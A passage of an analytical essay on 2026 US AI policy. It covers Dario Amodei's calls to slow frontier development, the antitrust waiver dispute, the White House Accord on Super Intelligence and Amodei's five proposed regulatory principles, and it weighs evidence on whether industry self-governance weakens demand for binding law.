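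Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, accused Amodei of wanting to let AI companies "police themselves" (Khan, in *Slippery slop*). That fairly describes the first step, but he had also asked for laws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which he wrote that the most effective way to slow development was to regulate every American frontier company, including "those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

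Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". According to Axios, Trump also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Anthropic and OpenAI can each decide separately to delay a model without making such an agreement, but if they agree to wait until March together, a court might treat that as an illegal restriction of output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an existing statute on joint research would protect the companies only partly. Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

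OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one. He said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Antitrust experts also pointed out that the authorities had previously said companies may share cybersecurity information. But agreeing on how fast to develop new models is very different from telling a competitor about a security flaw, so Amodei could be right that it requires one even if Lehane is right that sharing flaws does not.

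Sacks replied "Go ahead" to both chief executives on 13 September, in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He said Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the most capable AI and could slow down whenever they liked, without a new regulator or an antitrust waiver that would let them "form a cartel". He also thought slowing down was in their own interest, because they could face huge legal claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and because customers wanted predictable products. If they refused to act without new rules, he would take it as "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

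Sacks was right that either company could slow down alone. But he also said that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and antitrust law might forbid such an agreement. His claim that the two companies were a duopoly also soon looked doubtful. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding ability, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google could have gone ahead if Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped.

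Within a week of Sacks's post, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI, by then also known as SpaceXAI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the consumers claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. Public praise for the same idea from several executives is weak evidence of a secret or binding deal. Still, the lawsuit makes Amodei's worry about antitrust law look more reasonable than Sacks allowed.

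The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was also hostile to a waiver. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the administration later made the same complaint. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies shared the concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

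Ferguson makes a good point about the combination. Companies gain more from colluding when newcomers can't enter the market and undercut them, and an exemption would remove much of the legal risk. The danger depends on what the exemption covers. Companies would have little opportunity to harm customers if they could only compare the results of tests for biological risks, but if they could agree on release dates, they could protect their profits while claiming to act for safety.

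The accusation had also spread beyond Anthropic. In October 2025, Sacks had blamed Anthropic in particular for stirring up fear to win regulation. A year later he accused OpenAI as well, and Gomez accused "Silicon Valley incumbents". Musk, who had sided with Sacks against Reid Hoffman in 2025, now supported Amodei's call to slow down.

### What the companies signed

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reprints much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

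1. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls must address cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls too.
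4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The law requires listed companies to have a similar arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee on the board, and accountants work to common standards. But Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Each one can therefore choose its own auditor and help write the standards that the auditor applies.

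None of the four layers lets the government stop a release or limits how quickly the companies develop new models. Google's Gemini releases that autumn were consistent with everything it had signed.

Trump had said he would choose someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he has experience of supervising FINRA. But he can't fine a company for breaking the accord, which has no legal force. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. The definition could matter a great deal if Congress later used it to decide which developers a law covers.

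The outside checks have developed furthest at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had promised before the accord to admit evaluators. The American Conservative says Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but doubts that the laboratories have given them an employee's full access. He thinks the companies found such access expensive and awkward because they have trade secrets to protect. An auditor who can't see how a company trains its models might miss the most important problems.

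### Whether the accord replaced a law

After lunch with the executives on the day of the signing, Trump promised "tremendous self-regulation", Khan reports. This is the best evidence here for the self-governance thesis, because Trump was telling the public that the companies would regulate themselves, and Anthropic was among those vouching for the plan. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology.

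Khan thinks history gives reason for suspicion. Around 2018, Meta started initiatives to oversee its own conduct, which she thinks seemed intended mainly to "forestall government scrutiny". Almost a decade later, she writes, jury trials revealed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Her example supports part of the thesis, that a company can use self-governance to put off regulation, but it doesn't show how much this delayed any law.

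Trump had rejected guardrails about two weeks before the accord, so his opposition to regulation did not depend on it. The accord gave him a better way to defend that position, and it may even have been a small concession to people who wanted rules. The signers also accepted that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

Anthropic's signature probably helped the accord a little. If the company best known for warning about AI had refused to sign, journalists would have asked what was wrong with the agreement. Signing also made it look less like a deal among Trump's friends, since the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. But Zuckerberg emphasised that "every major American lab" had signed, which suggests that unanimity mattered more than any one company's reputation.

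The accord did not satisfy leading Democrats in Congress. In November a spokesperson for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said AI would be "a top priority of the new Democratic majority" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Republicans had already mostly followed Trump in avoiding new rules before the accord.

A clearer test may come in 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything the Democrats enacted. If Trump gave the accord as his reason for vetoing an AI bill, or Republican senators cited it when refusing to override him, that would be much stronger evidence for the thesis than a remark at a signing ceremony, especially if they mentioned Anthropic.

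Anthropic did not treat the accord as enough. By mid-October it was circulating a bill in Congress that would let the government block some models, and six weeks later Amodei asked for considerably more.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", in which he set out five principles for a federal law on companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company must assess the risks when it starts training a frontier model and when it begins using one internally, as well as before release. It must disclose serious incidents publicly.
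2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations they license, must test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee. Amodei's model is the supervision of banks.
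4. **A waiting period.** When a company trains a significantly more capable model, it must wait before using that model to improve future ones. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.
5. **Pace tied to safeguards.** An agency decides which safety and security measures each level of capability requires. It could stop the training or use of models that lack them.

The details come from Stanton, from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), and from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

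Amodei designed the fourth principle to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. He thinks today's AI can't do this but may be able to soon. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a company finished training a much better model on 1 January, a 90-day wait would keep it from using that model to help design the next one until the beginning of April. In the meantime, its researchers could study the model and could probably use it for safety work, which he would largely exempt.

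The fifth principle would have the widest effect. A developer could lose permission to train a model because its safeguards were too weak for the model's abilities, even if nobody could point to an imminent disaster. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power, and suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the agency in charge. The center would need far more authority than it has now, since the Commerce Department set it up to work with companies on a voluntary basis.

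| | White House accord, 29 September | Amodei's principles, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Federal law |
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator works with each company | Government or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside each company |
| Who can stop a model | Only the company | A government agency |
| Wait before a new model helps build its successors | None | 60 to 90 days at first |

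Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wants courts to keep holding AI companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the new regulations. This answers Sacks's complaint that the companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability.

Amodei's safeguards against abuse of government power are less developed. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei did ask for "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which would rule out another order like the June ban on Claude Fable 5. But Congress would still have to decide how quickly an agency must give its reasons and how a company could appeal.

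Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but thinks companies could evade parts of it. A developer that wanted to mislead regulators could write a risk report that would meet every formal requirement but reveal little. He sees Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53 as a sign that companies may write one document for the law and another for real use. Whether the first principle worked would depend on who reviewed the reports and whether they could reject them.

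### Why Amodei thinks promises are not enough

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies" to solve the whole problem. He argued that a single company could endanger the public by defecting, no matter how safely Anthropic and the others behaved.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If each of the six companies that signed the accord independently has a 95% chance of keeping its safety promises in a given year, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will break a promise. In practice the decisions are not independent, because a company that sees a rival breaking its promises has more reason to do the same. A law wouldn't guarantee compliance, but a company would have to weigh the advantage of breaking it against the risk of penalties or having a model blocked.

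Amodei also described what Anthropic was doing without a law. It had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress. He said no incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft, and to make the model behave more as the company intended.

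Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities. Anthropic began testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wanted Congress to require. It was therefore asking for a much stricter rule than it was willing to follow alone.

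Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It set Anthropic back less than it sounds, since smaller research projects continued. Some people on social media suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't easily check this, which is a good reason to give evaluators enough access to do so.

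Hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal for flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, UA.News reports. Two competitors had called for limits on their most advanced products on the same day, though the limits differed.

### The flotation and the charge of capture

Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. Hot Air, a conservative site, put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion and argued that Amodei wanted to build "a fence around frontier companies" in the United States. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also asked who would benefit most from his rules.

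Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the essay, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Amodei had asked Congress to slow AI down, and some investors may have thought regulation would protect the company. But the essay also gave them other reasons to buy, because it advertised what Claude could do. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was using Claude to replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day.

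Before the listing, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the rules it advocates could slow its growth. It also told investors repeatedly that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports. The two can conflict because a decision that makes AI safer could lose money for shareholders who bought at the listing.

The most specific accusation concerns the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Hot Air reprints a critic's claim that the draft defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York and about a hundredth of what the leading models now use. At $2 per chip-hour, such a training run would cost very roughly $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. If the bill placed its main duties on every company that trained such a model, Amodei would be wrong to say that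 the regulation he supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

Anthropic's June framework used the same number but added a financial condition. It applied only to developers that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up that spent $14 million on a model would be exempt. The accusation is therefore misleading unless Anthropic dropped this condition from the bill, in which case it is serious. The bill's text, if published, would show whether the condition was dropped.

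Critics on the right also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. Sacks said METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems and had investigated the Hugging Face attack, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, but notes that METR claims to take no money from AI companies. The financial conflict is simpler for Accenture, which has a strong reason to avoid upsetting its client if the reported contract is worth $200 million a year.

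The National Security Agency and the UK AI Security Institute both test advanced models, so Hot Air goes too far when it claims that Anthropic has built or funded the only organisations able to do this work. Amodei's plan also allows the government to supply the evaluators itself, which would answer much of the objection.

China is the harder problem for Amodei. Hot Air points out that his law would bind only American laboratories, and Amodei himself estimates that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation of American models by the full 90 days and Chinese developers didn't wait, the lead could disappear after two to four generations. The real loss would be smaller, because American researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei also wants to slow China down by blocking its access to advanced chips and data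 centres abroad and preventing the theft of American models. His plan depends heavily on those measures working.

### Critics who don't want the companies to write the rules

Critics on the left mostly agree with Amodei that AI needs binding rules, but they don't want him to choose them. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and asked why its chief executive should have so much influence over the pace of AI development.

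Gabriela Ramos, who worked on AI ethics at UNESCO, came closest to the self-governance thesis. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, she welcomed the September essay but suspected that its proposals might be "an effort to preempt government regulation" just as public pressure for it was growing. Her suspicion was reasonable in September, when Anthropic's only step had been voluntary. It is harder to maintain after the November essay, in which Amodei asked for government power over training and defended the states' right to go further.

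The October bill gives critics a stronger case because it would let the government block a model only if a disaster on the scale defined in SB 53 was foreseeable and imminent. Merchant (2026) called the proposal "a bad joke" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, and Lansing also objected.

The threshold is very high. If a tester found that a model could probably help terrorists make a virus, but nobody was known to be planning an attack, the company could argue that the risk was not imminent. Amodei's fifth principle would let an agency act in that case. Anthropic's draft therefore asked for a weaker power than Amodei requested in public six weeks later. The company may have written the draft to suit a Republican Congress, and Democrats won both chambers before Amodei made his proposal. Or Amodei may find it easier to ask for strong powers in an essay than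 in a bill. Anthropic's lobbying in the new Congress will help show which explanation is right.

The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*, written by a climate reporter, had raised this possibility in response to his June proposals. It compared AI companies to oil companies that endorsed a global carbon tax when there was no practical way to introduce one, while still lobbying against rules they disliked. Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts against the comparison, because that bill had a real chance of becoming law and did. The company's earlier efforts to weaken SB 1047 fit the comparison better.

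Khan wants lawmakers to start with existing law instead of executives' essays. She wants prosecutors and regulators to apply product liability, negligence and consumer protection laws to AI companies now, and to hold executives responsible for hacks by their systems. She also wants Congress to consider breaking up the largest AI companies, which Amodei did not propose. But her suggestions for new legislation include mandatory testing of advanced AI and truly independent supervision, so a law that Anthropic had no part in drafting might still resemble Amodei's second and third principles.

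## Whether the attacks count against the self-governance thesis

If the self-governance thesis is right, Anthropic makes regulation less likely, yet opponents of AI regulation have spent more than a year attacking the company. That looks like a reason to reject the thesis, since people don't usually attack someone who is helping them. How strong a reason it is depends on what the attackers disliked about Anthropic and on whether their behaviour is evidence about the voters and legislators who might otherwise demand binding rules.

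### Seven disputes compared

The last column of the table shows which steps of the thesis each dispute provides the most evidence on: (1) a laboratory publishes rules, (2) people infer that AI firms can police themselves, (3) demand for binding rules weakens, or weak rules take the place of strong ones, and (4) the risk from AI increases.

| Dispute | Who attacked | What they objected to | What Anthropic did next | Steps |
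|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's essay, October 2025 | Sacks and Krishnan | Warnings about AI, and support for state laws | Defended its record and SB 53 | 2 |
| State AI laws, 2025–2026 | The White House, investors and trade groups | Binding state rules | Kept opposing preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards | 3 |
| Super PACs, 2025–2026 | Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and the Brockmans | Binding rules, and a legislator who wrote them | Gave a second $20 million and asked for stricter rules | 3 |
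| The pledge to pause, February 2026 | People worried about AI risk | The loss of a self-imposed limit | Asked for government power to block releases | 1 and 2 |
| Military use and Claude Mythos, 2026 | The Pentagon, then the White House and the Commerce Department | Self-imposed limits on military use; later, who could use the newest models | Sued the Pentagon; agreed to work with the government on security standards | 1 and 2 |
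| The FINRA-style body, August 2026 | Sacks | Approval of models by a supervised industry body | Asked for a federal agency with wider powers | 3 |
| The slowdown and the accord, September–November 2026 | Sacks, Ferguson and critics on the left | An antitrust waiver, and rules shaped by the companies | Signed the accord, circulated a bill, then proposed a stricter law | 2 and 3 |

Nobody in these disputes measured whether AI became more dangerous as a result, so step 4 rests on argument alone.

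The substance of the attacks matters more than their frequency. In the disputes over state laws, election spending and the FINRA-style body, the attackers opposed rules that companies would have to obey. As early as October 2025, Axios reported that the quarrel between Sacks and Clark was as much about state regulation as federal. Anthropic's published safety policy was never the attackers' main complaint. Someone who opposes AI laws can have no objection to that policy and still dislike the company's lobbying.

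Sacks took almost this position in September 2026, when he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves and attacked their request for new rules in the same post. The White House had recommended "industry-led standards" to Congress in March, and Trump promised "tremendous self-regulation" on the day he signed the accord. So some of the people who attacked Anthropic for supporting regulation by law approved of self-governance as a substitute. We would expect this if the thesis were right, but it's easy to miss if we count every attack as the same kind of hostility.

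The Pentagon dispute is different because officials punished Anthropic for limits it had set for itself, but it is still poor evidence against the thesis. The Pentagon was a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on a product, and its officials weren't deciding whether the AI industry needed a law. Critics of the abandoned pledge to pause instead wanted Anthropic to restrain itself more, and some concluded that voluntary promises don't work. Step 2 would have failed if legislators had reached the same conclusion, but these critics were mostly writing for people who follow AI safety closely.

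Over the same period, Anthropic went from asking for compulsory disclosure to asking for an agency with power over training. A company that preferred to govern itself could have used the hostility as an excuse to stop asking for regulation. But the attacks may have had little to do with the change in its requests, because AI models also became much more capable and voters turned against the industry.

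### The argument from hostility

Someone who thinks the attacks refute the thesis could argue like this:

1. If Anthropic's example made binding rules less likely, well-informed opponents of those rules would notice.
2. They would then praise the company, or at least leave it alone.
3. In fact they attacked it.
4. So Anthropic's example probably doesn't make binding rules less likely.

The first premise is plausible. Investors who spend tens of millions of dollars on politics can hire people who know what legislators find persuasive. Some of the attackers also worked in the White House and negotiated with legislators themselves.

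The second premise is weaker, because Anthropic both sets an example and lobbies. Suppose its example lowers the chance of a strict federal law by 5 percentage points, but its lobbying and donations raise it by 10. The thesis would be right about the example, but investors who dislike the law would still have good reason to attack the company, since overall it makes the law 5 points more likely. Their hostility therefore suggests that people with money at stake think Anthropic makes regulation more likely on balance, but it doesn't show that the company's good reputation does nothing to make regulation less likely.

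TechCrunch made a related point in its October 2025 report on the quarrel between Sacks and Clark. It remarked that a truly sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture would probably not involve making an enemy of the federal government. This is a good reply to Sacks, because such a strategy needs regulators willing to favour the company, and Anthropic had annoyed the people who would appoint them.

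But the remark doesn't rule out capture. Anthropic could have hoped to get what it wanted from state governments or a later Congress, and Democrats won both chambers thirteen months afterwards. It could also have sought capture with a poor strategy. TechCrunch's argument is about whether Anthropic wanted to capture regulators, so it has almost no bearing on whether voters and legislators relax when they see a careful company.

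### Sincere and self-interested support for the same rule

Sincere and self-interested people often support the same law, but people on both sides of this dispute tend to treat sincerity and self-interest as alternatives. Albergotti said it was a "convenient line" for accelerationists that AI safety is merely a commercial tactic, while Sacks at first presented Anthropic's fear as a strategy.

The best-known account of this is *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle had once believed that regulators adopted wasteful rules because they didn't understand economics. After he began reviewing proposed regulations for the government, he found that many regulators understood it quite well. He also found that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared he would succeed in getting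 rid of them.

Yandle's example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and their support made the laws respectable. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they profited when their legal competitors had to shut for the day. He thought the most successful efforts of this kind respond to a real public concern with a "solution" that also moves money from one group to another.

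Anthropic may support regulation both out of sincere concern and because it benefits commercially. Amodei could believe that AI might kill millions of people and also know that a particular rule would cost his competitors more than it costs him. According to MRC Free Speech America, Sacks accepted something like this in March 2026, when he stopped insisting on a commercial motive and described his remaining criticism as a "philosophical objection" to rules that help big companies.

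The comparison is imperfect because Sunday closing laws shut down bootleggers' competitors but left bootleggers free to trade, while SB 53 places its main duties on Anthropic itself. The company is more like a large brewery that supports hygiene rules it already meets. It can benefit if the rules force other large breweries to spend more, but it must also follow the rules.

Yandle also thought regulators like simple rules, because these are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. A threshold of 10^26 computing operations or $500 million in revenue is simple, but a company could also most easily gain an advantage there, by suggesting a number that catches a competitor or spares itself. Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of the revenue exemption in SB 53. Anthropic is far above the threshold, so the exemption did not spare it, but such details are worth checking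 in any bill the company helps to write.

The opponents of regulation also include both "Baptists", who object on principle, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit. Sacks wrote in August 2026 that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize", as Kahn reported. That is a serious concern, and many people who hold no shares in AI companies agree with it. It also suits investors who own parts of hundreds of start-ups.

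Yandle later called his idea a "crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, although by then other economists had used it to explain antitrust law and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. It is crude partly because almost every law benefits somebody, so a critic can almost always find a bootlegger. This limits what anyone can infer from an attack. Bar owners would have fought a Sunday closing law whatever the Baptists believed, and their anger would have shown only that they expected to lose money.

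### Why opponents might attack Anthropic even if the thesis is true

The self-governance thesis concerns people who might demand binding rules, such as voters, campaigners and senators. Sacks, Andreessen and Brockman are not in that group. Even if they dislike Anthropic intensely, a senator could still read about its safety policy and decide that legislation can wait. That senator would probably not announce or explain the decision. The public record therefore contains many people who attacked Anthropic and very few who were reassured by it, even if the second group is larger.

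Opponents may also attack anyone who supports AI laws, however mild the laws are. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) reported in April that super PACs had labelled the whole AI safety community "doomers" and accused it of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Many people in that community have sharply criticised the company. The White House likewise called Utah's fairly narrow bill "unfixable". If opponents react this way to every proposal, we can infer from their attacks on Anthropic that it supported some regulation, but not how much effect its reputation had.

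Sacks had a particular reason to react strongly. He connected Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials with Andreessen's claim that the Biden administration had planned to block AI start-ups and limit the industry to two or three companies under tight federal control. Someone who believed that claim would see even a modest disclosure law as a step towards such control.

An attack can also improve the target's reputation among people who distrust the attacker. Nolan reported that Reid Hoffman praised Anthropic within about a week of Sacks's accusation. A Democratic legislator who had never heard of SB 53 might have concluded that a company Sacks disliked must be trustworthy. If she then accepted Anthropic's view of how much regulation was enough, the attack would have strengthened step 2 of the thesis.

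Some on the left reacted differently. Noah wants AI regulation but doesn't trust Anthropic to design it, and *The New Republic* filed his article under "Regulatory Capture". Lina Khan was also suspicious of the company. So the charge of regulatory capture that Sacks made popular among opponents of regulation has spread to people who want much more regulation. They seem to trust Anthropic less without wanting fewer laws.

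### How attacks can narrow the range of debate

Attacks on a modest law can also make it look like the strictest law anyone could reasonably want. Imagine a scale on which 0 means no AI law, 3 means companies must publish their safety plans, 6 means the government can block dangerous models, and 10 means a ban on training more powerful models. Suppose legislators tend to settle halfway between the most lenient and the strictest proposals they take seriously. They end up at 1.5 if they consider only an investor who wants 0 and a laboratory that wants 3, but at 3 if they also take seriously a campaigner who wants 6.

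When Sacks called state laws like SB 53 a "regulatory frenzy", he treated a 3 as though it were close to 10. If that persuades legislators, people who want much stricter rules drop out of the discussion, and Anthropic becomes its most demanding participant. Weak rules would then replace strong ones, as step 3 describes. The attacks would have helped cause this, so it would be a mistake to cite them as evidence against the thesis.

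California's experience only partly supports this idea. Legislators weakened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, which fits the pattern of compromise. But Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture two weeks after Newsom signed the law, so his attack can't have weakened it.

The range of debate in Washington widened in 2026. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on Biden's National Security Council, told GZERO Media in April that opposing all AI regulation would soon be "politically untenable". Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, thought in the same article that a federal requirement to limit model releases was unlikely, and she expected start-ups, laboratories and investors to react badly to one. Within two months the government had temporarily banned foreigners from using two of Anthropic's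 models, and by September OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules.

Any pressure the attacks on Anthropic created for weaker regulation was outweighed by pressure for stronger regulation, most likely from the hacking abilities of new models, the Hugging Face attack and growing public hostility to AI. The range of debate might still have widened further if Sacks and the super PACs had stayed out of it.

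### How much the attacks should change anyone's mind

Some arithmetic helps to show how much depends on these objections. All of the probabilities here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose someone starts out thinking the self-governance thesis is 50% likely to be true. She also thinks opponents of regulation would be 50% likely to attack a company like Anthropic if the thesis is true and 70% likely if it is false. Imagine 200 possible worlds, with the thesis true in 100 of them. Opponents attack the company in 50 of the worlds where the thesis is true and in 70 of the worlds where it is false. The thesis is therefore true in 50 of the 120 worlds with attacks, or about 42%. The attacks should lower her confidence slightly, from 50% to about 42%.

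Now suppose she thinks the probability that opponents would attack a company that was weakening the demand for law is only 0.1. They then attack in 10 of the worlds where the thesis is true and still in 70 of those where it is false. The thesis is true in 10 of the 80 worlds with attacks, so her confidence in the thesis falls to 12.5%.

| Chance of attacks if the thesis is true | Chance of attacks if it is false | Confidence in the thesis after the attacks |
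|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 12.5% |

Only the first column changes. The whole disagreement is about how probable the attacks would be if Anthropic did make self-governance look adequate. People who think the attacks refute the thesis are assuming a probability close to 0.1, usually without saying so.

That number is hard to defend, because Anthropic lobbied for laws throughout this period and its opponents also reacted strongly to other supporters of those laws. A figure between 0.5 and 0.7 seems much more reasonable, so the attacks should change a neutral person's mind only slightly or not at all.

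The seven disputes are far from independent. Sacks took part in at least four of them and made much the same argument each time. Once we know that he opposes AI regulation and thinks Anthropic is behind it, we learn very little from his next attack. If we treated the disputes as independent, and each lowered the odds by the same amount as in the 0.5 example, confidence in the thesis would fall too far, from 50% to about 9%. The disputes over the RSP and the Pentagon contract involved different complaints, so they don't belong in the calculation at all.

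Evidence for the thesis can easily cancel a small drop in confidence. Suppose that a president opposed to regulation would publicly promise "tremendous self-regulation" with probability 0.5 if the thesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. Someone whose confidence had fallen to 42% because of the attacks should then raise it to about 54%. These numbers are no more reliable than the others, but they suggest that a year of attacks by opponents of regulation might be weaker evidence than a single observation of how politicians use the companies' promises.

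### Experiments on voluntary rules and demand for law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, proposed that companies can adopt modest rules for themselves as a political strategy, to prevent the government from imposing stricter ones. They ran experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials to test how voluntary rules affect the people who might demand regulation.

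The researchers asked people how much they supported a strict regulation, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. Malhotra (2019) explains that the programmes differed in two ways. Companies promised to use either 70% recycled plastic, which he calls deep, or only 30%, which he calls shallow, and the promise came from either every company in the industry or just half of them.

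Relatively modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was largest when every company took part. The team also simulated political contests between supporters and opponents of regulation:

| Voluntary programme | Simulated contests in which supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| All companies, deep promises | 4% |
| All companies, shallow promises | 16% |

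A shallow promise by the whole industry achieved about four-fifths of what a deep one did. When fewer companies took part, the chance of regulation fell only slightly. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", because people pay more attention to how many companies join than to what those companies do. The simulated results probably make the change in opinion look larger than it was, since a shift from 52% to 48% support can turn a victory into a defeat.

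These findings suggest that industry-wide commitments are a greater concern for the self-governance thesis than one company's policy. One careful laboratory is a narrow programme, so the RSP alone should have had little effect on demand for law. The voluntary commitments of 2023 and the White House accord are much closer to the programmes that worked, because nearly all the leading American developers signed and the promises were fairly shallow. Anthropic could still have contributed by publishing a policy that its competitors copied, making it an industry practice.

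But other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023), Kim, Macey and Underhill ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the US population. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives an interesting answer.

In the first experiment, some people read about Coca-Cola's promises to reduce plastic waste and others did not. Some also learned that the company supported or opposed a law requiring deposits on bottles. The promises made no statistically significant difference to support for the law. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but didn't make its position on the law more persuasive.

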